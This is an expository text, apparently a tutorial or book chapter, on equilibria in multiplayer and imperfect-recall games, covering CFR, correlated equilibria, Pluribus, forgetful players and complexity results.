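CFR runs on games with any number of players, and each player's average regret still goes to zero. This leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks one of the *T* iterations at random, and everyone plays their strategy from that iteration. If each player's average regret is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε by deciding before the pick to play a fixed strategy instead.

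In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomize independently, without a mediator. The difference matters even in a tiny game:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose both players choose A in odd rounds and B in even rounds. Each averages 1.5 per round. Player 1 would have averaged only 1 by always choosing A and 0.5 by always choosing B, so player 1 has no regret, and neither does player 2. A mediator who tosses a coin and recommends "both A" or "both B" gives the same result.

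Under the average strategies, each player independently chooses A half the time, so the players match only half the time and player 1 averages 0.75. Player 1 would average 1 by always choosing A, so these strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. Adding an inactive third player, as in the previous section, makes the game zero-sum, so the same failure occurs in three-player zero-sum games.

To keep the guarantee, an algorithm must store a sample of the individual iterations, and the players need a shared random signal to choose among them. Poker programs output the average strategies, without a stored sample or a shared signal.

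### Which correlated equilibria can be computed

In a tree game, it matters when the mediator speaks and what happens to players who don't follow the advice.

- In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to commit to all the recommendations before seeing any.
- In a correlated equilibrium, each player learns their complete recommended plan at the start and can then depart from it.
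- In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced in 2008, each recommendation is in a sealed envelope that the player opens on reaching the decision. A player who disobeys gets no more envelopes.

Every correlated equilibrium is also an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, because players who know less about their recommendations have fewer ways to profit by disobeying them.

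According to *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019), an algorithm by Wan Huang and von Stengel finds an extensive-form correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for any number of players, even with chance moves. Finding the one with the highest total payoff takes polynomial time for two players without chance moves, but is NP-hard with chance moves or more than two players.

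Huang and von Stengel's algorithm uses the ellipsoid method and is too slow for all but tiny games. For two players, Farina and colleagues rewrote the problem as a zero-sum game between the mediator and a deviator who looks for the most profitable way to disobey, so first-order methods for zero-sum games apply. In 2020, Andrea Celli and colleagues found a version of regret minimization that converges to an extensive-form correlated equilibrium for any number of players.

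### Avoiding dominated actions

Regret matching has a stronger guarantee in games with strictly dominated actions, which are actions that always give a lower payoff than some mixture of the others. It eventually stops using these actions, although a coarse correlated equilibrium can include them.

Suppose action *a* always yields at least *c* less than action *b*. After *T* rounds, *b*'s total regret is at least *cT* larger than *a*'s. Regret matching plays *a* only if *a*'s total regret is positive, in which case *b*'s exceeds *cT*. But with *N* actions and a payoff range of Δ, no action's total regret can exceed Δ√(*NT*), so the player stops using *a* after at most *N*Δ²/*c*² rounds. With two actions, a payoff range of 4 and *c* = 1, that is 32 rounds. The same argument then applies to actions that are dominated only when nobody plays *a*, and so on.

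Richard Gibson extended this result to CFR in work on multiplayer poker that became his 2014 thesis. In a game tree, the difference between the totals grows only when chance and the other players' actions lead to the decision, so the result requires this to happen often enough. Avoiding dominated actions was enough to win a mock tournament in a small poker game. But in the table above, neither action is dominated, so the guarantee does not rule out either one.

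Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, presents a test for dominated actions, which can be removed before a solver starts. An action is dominated if switching to a mixture of the other actions at the same information set, and changing nothing else, raises the player's payoff whatever the opponent does. The test runs in polynomial time because it uses dual variables, as the linear program for zero-sum games does, instead of checking every opponent strategy separately, which would take exponential time.

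The test covers only two-player games and decisions after which the player never moves again. In two-player Kuhn poker, it would remove calling with the jack and folding with the king. Betting with the queen then becomes weakly dominated by checking and then calling any bet, but the test can't detect this because a player who checks may have to act again.

Ganzfried applied it to a version of two-player no-limit hold'em in which players can only bet everything or fold. Each player has one of 169 kinds of hand.

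| Stacks, in big blinds | Hands still undecided: player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84 | 73 |
| 5 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

Removing dominated actions is more useful in games with more players, because a linear program can solve this game without it. With any number of players, every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original. Ganzfried cites a three-player game that an algorithm solved in under 3 seconds with dominated actions removed, but couldn't solve in 24 hours with them included. Nobody has yet extended the polynomial-time test to three players.

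### Games made of two-player games

In some many-player games, low regret does lead to a Nash equilibrium. One example is a game in which each pair of players plays a two-player zero-sum game, each player uses the same strategy against everyone, and each player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from these games. Because each part of the sum involves only one opponent, a fixed strategy earns the same against the opponents' average strategies as it would have earned on average over the actual rounds.

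If each of the *n* players has an average regret of at most ε, a player's best response to the others' average strategies earns at most ε more than that player's average payoff during the run. These average payoffs sum to zero, so the best-response payoffs sum to at most *n*ε. The payoffs from the average strategies also sum to zero, so no player can gain more than *n*ε by deviating.

Revan MacQueen and James Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, extended this to games that are only close to such sums. They also bounded how badly a player's strategy can do if the opponents don't play as they did in training. An equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee such a bound, because a player might lose to one opponent and make up for it against another, who could then change strategy. The bound therefore also requires the equilibrium to be close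 to an equilibrium of each two-player game.

Most hands of multiplayer poker soon come down to two players, which may partly explain why regret minimization does well in the game. Multiplayer poker is still not a sum of two-player games, since three players can compete for the same pot.

### Three-player poker

In 2010, Nick Abou Risk and Duane Szafron found that CFR came close to an equilibrium of three-player Kuhn poker, but not of three-player Leduc poker. In 2013, Szafron, Gibson and Nathan Sturtevant described a family of equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker in which one player can move winnings from one opponent to the other by changing a single probability. So, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can lower the earnings of a player who follows an equilibrium strategy without earning less themselves.

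Abou Risk and Szafron also used CFR to build programs for three-player limit hold'em, which took first and second place in the three-player event of the 2009 computer poker competition. Gibson's program won the event in 2012. He also modified CFR so that it produced an equally strong strategy in a quarter of the time and with half the memory. Nobody has computed how far these strategies are from equilibrium.

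Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm computed strategies for the end of a three-player no-limit hold'em tournament in which players can only bet everything or fold. Their 2008 algorithm combines fictitious play with repeated updates of the value of each possible distribution of chips. A year later, they showed that such an algorithm can converge to strategies that are not an equilibrium. They therefore calculated exactly how much each player could gain by deviating from their solution, which is an ordinary optimization problem when the other two players' strategies are fixed. No player could gain more than 0.5 percent of the tournament entry fee.

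### Pluribus

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm described in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Its blueprint strategy comes from Monte Carlo CFR, with six copies of the program playing a simplified game. Computing the blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server with less than 512 gigabytes of memory, and renting the server would have cost about $144.

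During play, Pluribus mostly uses the blueprint in the first betting round, then searches for a better strategy a limited number of moves ahead. It needs a value for each position where the search stops, and it would be a mistake to assume that everyone follows one fixed strategy from there on. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a search stops after player 1's hidden choice and assumes that player 2 will mix equally. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so always choosing rock looks as good as any other strategy.

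Pluribus instead lets each player choose among four ways of continuing, which are the blueprint strategy and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A predictable strategy then does badly in the search, because the opponents can choose the continuation that best exploits it.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million playing poker.

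| Format | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 2 × 5,000 | 32 | 15 |

Both results are statistically significant after a correction that removes much of the luck. As with the two-player programs, winning doesn't show that Pluribus plays close to an equilibrium, and the game is far too large to check this by computing a best response.

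An equilibrium strategy also would not necessarily win. In the two-by-two table above, "both A" and "both B" are equilibria, but if player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B, both get nothing. In two-player zero-sum games, combining strategies from different equilibria always gives another equilibrium, but this is not true in general. Brown and Sandholm therefore argue that the goal in multiplayer games should be to beat people consistently, not to reach a particular theoretical solution.

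### Could any learning rule always reach an equilibrium?

A better learning rule might succeed where these methods fail. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) study rules that compute the players' next strategies as a continuous function of their current ones. They ask whether such a rule can converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game and from every starting point while taking only polynomial time per step. They allow exponentially many steps, so the PPAD-completeness of finding an equilibrium doesn't settle the question.

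In 2023, Jason Milionis and colleagues found a three-by-three game for which no rule converges to equilibrium. But their proof uses a strong definition of convergence, and the game depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no games have. Biggar and colleagues point out that without these conditions, a rule can simply pick an equilibrium and move straight toward it.

Each step of this rule is as hard to compute as the equilibrium itself. One step gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time. With two players, the equilibrium conditions along a line are quadratic inequalities in one unknown, so an algorithm can find an equilibrium by sorting their roots. If the steps could be computed in polynomial time, every problem in PPAD could therefore be solved in polynomial time.

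Biggar and colleagues also construct a rule that can lead to different equilibria from different starting points. If this rule could be computed efficiently, it could be used to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would have a fast randomized algorithm.

A more general theorem covers every rule that has an easily computed measure of progress, a number that always changes in the same direction until play reaches an equilibrium. An equilibrium could then be found by repeated small improvements, which would put the problem in PLS as well as PPAD. PPAD would then equal CLS, which few researchers believe.

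Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no efficient rule of any kind exists unless P = PPAD. They also show why this may be difficult to prove. The usual approach would be to query a hypothetical rule at a few points and use the answers to find an equilibrium. But an adversary can answer every query with a tiny step in a direction that the questioner could have computed without the query, so the answers don't help. The adversary can then complete the rule so that it converges to an equilibrium from every start.

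The conjecture covers only rules without memory, so it doesn't apply to CFR, which stores regret totals, or to the path-following methods, which store λ. With memory, two players could run Lemke's algorithm together, one step per round. Each round would take polynomial time, and they would always reach an equilibrium, though possibly after exponentially many rounds.

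## What goes wrong when players can forget?

Nearly every method so far relies on perfect recall. Without it, behavior strategies can no longer replace mixed ones, some zero-sum games have no equilibrium in behavior strategies, and finding a good strategy can be NP-hard even for a player with no opponent.

### A penalty taker who forgets

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, but by then has forgotten the first choice. The shot works only if the two choices agree. The goalkeeper sees neither choice and jumps left or right. For simplicity, a goal is worth 1 to the shooter and anything else 0.

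With a mixed strategy, the shooter can toss a coin before the game to choose between the plans "left twice" and "right twice". The two choices then always agree, and the shooter scores half the time whatever the goalkeeper does.

With a behavior strategy, the shooter picks left with probability *p* the first time and, independently, with probability *q* the second time. Copying the coin toss would require *pq* = 1/2 and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1/2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *p* + *q* = 1, but then *pq* is at most 1/4, so no behavior strategy is equivalent to the coin toss.

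Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper state it, is that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy. So every game without perfect recall, like the shooter's, has some mixed strategy with no equivalent behavior strategy.

Some players even forget whether they have already faced a decision. This is called absentmindedness, and it occurs when one path through the tree passes through the same information set more than once. The standard example is the absentminded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. In a simple version, the driver has to pass the first exit and take the second to get home, but the exits look alike and the driver can't remember having passed one. "Always exit" and "always continue" both fail, so every mixture of them fails too. A driver who tosses a coin at each exit gets home a quarter of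 the time, so this behavior strategy has no mixed equivalent.

### A zero-sum game without an equilibrium

The shoot-out has no equilibrium in behavior strategies. If the goalkeeper jumps left more often than right, the shooter's only best response is "right twice", but then the goalkeeper should always jump right. The same argument rules out jumping right more often. If the goalkeeper jumps each way half the time, "left twice" and "right twice" both score half the time. Any randomized behavior strategy scores less often, because the two choices sometimes differ. The shooter therefore has to commit to one side, and the goalkeeper should then always jump to that side instead of splitting evenly.

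*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives a counterexample of this kind, and the shoot-out is a variation on it. Nash's theorem still holds because it is about mixed strategies, and two coin tosses do form a mixed equilibrium. But to play it, the shooter would have to remember the result of the toss when making the second decision, and in this game the shooter cannot.

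The shooter can guarantee 1/4 with a behavior strategy (by tossing a coin at each decision), while the goalkeeper can only hold the shooter to 1/2. With perfect recall, these two values are always equal. Tewolde and colleagues proved that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the two values are equal.

*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that a weaker kind of equilibrium, the multiselves equilibrium, always exists. It treats a player as controlling only the current decision and taking their own behavior elsewhere as given. In the shoot-out, tossing a coin at every decision is a multiselves equilibrium, because the shooter gains nothing by changing either choice alone. Such equilibria can be very bad, though. Suppose there is no goalkeeper, and the shooter gets 1 for choosing left twice, 1,000 for choosing right twice,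 and 0 for choosing one of each. Choosing left twice is still a multiselves equilibrium, because changing one choice alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0.

### A team as one forgetful player

The shoot-out is the same game as the earlier one in which two teammates must match each other while an opponent guesses their choice. The first teammate makes the shooter's first choice, and the second teammate makes the shooter's second.

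Any team with shared payoffs and private information can be treated as one player, who "forgets" whatever the last member knew when the move passes to the next. Bridge partners, for example, share a score but can't see each other's cards. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) point out in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* that, conversely, a forgetful player who isn't absentminded is equivalent to a team with one member for each information set.

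The two descriptions differ in who can deviate. If the shoot-out is a game with three separate players, it has an equilibrium in which everyone tosses a coin, because each teammate can change only one of the two choices. A single shooter can change both at once and improve from 1/4 to 1/2. Teammates who share a random plan can play every mixed strategy available to the forgetful player.

### The step that fails in the sequence form

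The linear program for zero-sum games works only if every information set has a single parent sequence. The shooter's second decision has two, "left" and "right", so the constraints on the realization plan are no longer linear. The same happens with the poker player who forgets the card after checking.

If the goalkeeper jumps left with probability *k*,  the shooter's expected payoff is

*pq*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*k*.

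The payoff contains products of the shooter's own probabilities, and changing variables to a realization plan does not remove them. In larger trees, the payoff is a polynomial whose degree can reach the number of decisions the player makes on one path.

In games with perfect recall, payoffs written in behavior strategies are polynomials too, but they have a special structure. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, describe it for one player with two actions at each information set. Some decision, with probability *x* for its first action, splits the payoff into

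*x f*₀ + (1 − *x*) *f*₁ + *f*₂,

where the three parts have no variables in common, and each part splits again in the same way. We can therefore maximize *f*₀ and *f*₁ separately and then put all the probability on the larger one, as the bottom-up pass for a best response does. In the shoot-out, *f*₀ is *q*(1 − *k*) and *f*₁ is (1 − *q*)*k*. Both contain *q*, and raising it helps one and hurts the other.

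Occasionally, a game with forgetting still has a payoff polynomial with the good structure because terms cancel. Gimbert and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for this, and a game that passes can be converted into one with perfect recall and solved quickly.

### Logic problems hidden in a player's memory

Koller and Megiddo proved in *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form* (1992) that it is NP-hard to decide whether a forgetful player can guarantee a given payoff. The proof uses forgetting to force the player to be consistent.

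Given a 3-SAT formula, player 2 picks one of its clauses. Player 1 is then asked, one at a time, whether each of the three variables in the clause is true. All questions about the same variable form one information set, so player 1 doesn't know which clause is being tested or what the earlier questions were. Player 1 gets 1 if at least one answer makes the clause true, and 0 otherwise.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, player 1 can answer according to it and always win. If none does, player 1's more likely answers for each variable form an assignment that leaves some clause unsatisfied, and player 2 can pick that clause. Player 1 gives each of the three losing answers with probability at least 1/2, and so loses at least 1/8 of the time. The guaranteed payoff is either 1 or at most 7/8, so even a rough estimate of it would be enough to solve 3-SAT. With perfect recall, player 1 could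 adapt later answers to earlier questions, and a strategy would no longer amount to one fixed assignment.

Replacing player 2 with a chance move that picks a random clause leaves a one-player game whose payoff is the fraction of clauses satisfied. An unsatisfiable formula might fail in just one clause out of thousands, so its best payoff can be very close to 1. However, the PCP theorem implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the one-player problem is NP-hard for any constant error below 1/8. Computing a best response is also a one-player problem, so it is NP-hard for a forgetful player, as *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) notes.

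Deciding whether a team can guarantee a win is NP-hard even when the team has only two players who each act once. In a game that Li and colleagues describe, an opponent picks two points of a network, possibly the same point twice, and shows one to each teammate. Each teammate names one of three colors. They must name the same color for the same point and different colors for neighboring points. They can guarantee a win exactly when the network can be colored with three colors so that neighbors always differ, and deciding whether such a coloring exists is NP-complete. Choosing a shared plan at random doesn't help, because a mixture that always wins can only contain plans that always win.

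If both players forget, the problem is probably harder still. Koller and Megiddo showed that finding the pure strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is then Σ₂ᴾ-complete, and Σ₂ᴾ is believed to be larger than NP. Even checking a proposed strategy means searching through the opponent's possible replies.

### Games without chance moves

In *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen asked how much of the difficulty comes from chance. In a two-player game with perfect recall and no chance moves, a player can find the pure strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff in time proportional to the size of the tree.

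Once player 1 has fixed a pure strategy, nothing in the game is random. Player 2 can then plan the whole path in advance and gains nothing from seeing player 1's moves, so the algorithm can treat player 2 as having perfect information. It works up from the leaves. At each of player 1's information sets, it finds each action's worst result over all the nodes in the set, since player 2 can steer play to any of them, and picks the action whose worst result is best.

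Jean Blair and colleagues showed in 1996 that, in games with chance moves, deciding whether a player has a pure plan that guarantees a given payoff is NP-hard even with perfect recall. Li and colleagues give a short proof. Chance draws one number from a list, and player 1 sees it and either takes or leaves it. Player 2 sees neither the number nor the choice and picks one of two payoff rules. If the numbers that player 1's plan would take add up to *S*, player 1 averages *S* under one rule and 2*k* − *S* under the other. A pure plan can therefore guarantee *k* only if some of the numbers add up to exactly *k*, and deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Randomizing makes the problem easy, because player 1 can take each number with a probability that makes the expected total *k*, as long as the whole list adds up to at least *k*.

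Absentmindedness can make the best behavior strategy harder to find than the best pure strategy. In a one-player game without chance moves, the best pure strategy is easy to find because it leads to the best leaf that can be reached without taking two different actions at the same information set. Hansen and colleagues proved that finding the best behavior strategy in such games is NP-hard.

In their proof, the player picks a random clause without a chance move. For a formula with *m* = 2*ʳ* clauses, the player first chooses left or right 2*r* times, always at the same information set, so the probability of left is the same number *p* each time. The choices come in pairs. If the two choices in a pair agree, the game ends with payoff 0. Otherwise, "left, right" counts as a 0 and "right, left" as a 1. Both have probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the *r* bits select each clause with the same probability,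 which is at most 1/4*ʳ* = 1/*m*². The player then answers questions about the clause's variables as before. The expected payoff is at most *m* × 1/*m*² = 1/*m*, and the player can reach this bound only if the formula is satisfiable.

| Game | Best guaranteed pure strategy | Best guaranteed behavior strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum, perfect recall, no chance moves | Linear time | Polynomial time |
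| Two players, zero-sum, perfect recall, chance moves | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| One absentminded player, no chance moves | Linear time | NP-hard |
| One forgetful player, chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Deciding whether a zero-sum game without perfect recall has an equilibrium is also NP-hard, even without chance moves. In Hansen and colleagues' reduction, player 1 must name the same clause twice but forgets the first answer before giving the second, and loses *m*³ if the two answers differ. Player 2 then answers questions about the clause's variables without knowing the clause, and player 1 gets 1 if the answers don't satisfy it.

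If the formula is satisfiable, player 2 can answer with a satisfying assignment, and the game has an equilibrium with payoff 0. If it is unsatisfiable, the penalty forces player 1 to name one clause almost all the time, like the shooter who must commit to one side. Player 2 can then keep player 1's payoff close to 0 by satisfying that clause. But player 1 could get at least 1/8 by switching to a clause that is false when each variable takes player 2's more likely answer, so there is no equilibrium.

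### One player and any polynomial

The average payoff of a player who can forget is a polynomial in the probabilities of the player's choices. Gimbert and colleagues proved the converse, that every polynomial is the average payoff of some one-player game. The game for 3*x*² + 5*xy* − 8*y*² − 1 has two decisions, called *x* and *y* after the probabilities of choosing left at each. Chance first picks one of the four terms with equal probability. If it picks 5*xy*, the player makes decision *x* and then decision *y*, and gets 4 × 5 = 20 for choosing left both times and 0 otherwise. If it picks 3*x*², the player faces decision *x* twice and gets 12 for choosing left both times and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the four terms gives the polynomial.

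Finding the best strategy for a one-player game is therefore the same problem as maximizing a polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1. The polynomial can contain squares or higher powers only if the game has absentmindedness. Without absentmindedness, the payoff is linear in each variable, so some pure strategy is optimal, and deciding whether the player can reach a given payoff is NP-complete. With it, this decision is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem that is at least as hard as any in NP and can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde et al., 2023) shows that solving these games is NP-hard even when the tree has depth three and a single information set.

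The best probabilities can also be irrational. In a game from Hansen and colleagues, an absentminded player chooses left or right three times, and the expected payoff, −2*p*³ − (1 − *p*)³, is highest at *p* = √2 − 1. With two players, the guaranteed payoff can be irrational too. If a goal on the left is worth 2 in the shoot-out and a goal on the right 1, the most the shooter can guarantee is 6 − 4√2 ≈ 0.34. Gimbert and colleagues combined games of this form to show that the problem is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, even when one player forgets only their own moves and the opponent has perfect recall.

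A point where the payoff has no upward slope in any allowed direction is easier to find than a global optimum. Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that, in a one-player game, these points are the multiselves equilibria under one definition of the term. Finding one to within an exponentially small error is CLS-complete, but finding one to within an error that is inverse-polynomial in the size of the game takes polynomial time.

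Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested algorithms on 61 such problems. Gurobi, which searches for the global optimum, finished only on tiny ones. Regret matching, applied to the gradient of the payoff polynomial, converged faster than projected gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude, and found strategies that were at least as good. This does not follow from any theorem about zero-sum games, because the payoff here is not linear in the strategy.

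### Forgetting on purpose

Designers sometimes want a program to forget. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that isn't allowed to store information about the driver. Another is an AI system that its developers test in simulation, where the test works only if the system can't tell the simulation from the real world.

Poker programs use abstractions in which players forget because they make better use of memory. Suppose an abstraction sorts hands into 10 groups in each of four betting rounds. A player with perfect recall has to remember all four groups, which makes 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations in the last round for each betting sequence. A player who forgets the earlier groups could use the same memory for 10,000 groups in the last round alone, which would describe the current hand much more precisely. Abstractions of this kind were a key part of the first programs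 to beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em.

When players can forget, CFR's regret bound no longer applies in general. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) identifies cases in which it still holds. One is a dice version of poker in which each player privately rolls one die before each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. In the second round, a player who remembers only the total has 11 cases to distinguish instead of 36. CFR on this smaller game still converges to an equilibrium of the full game, because a 1 and a 4 lead to the same later decisions and payoffs as a 2 and a 3, and the opponent can't tell the two pairs apart.

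If the merged situations have slightly different payoffs, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the difference, so in poker it is as uninformative as the earlier bound for merged hands. We can still measure the quality of the resulting strategy if the real game is small enough to traverse. The opponent has perfect recall in the real game, so the usual bottom-up pass computes their best response to the forgetful strategy.
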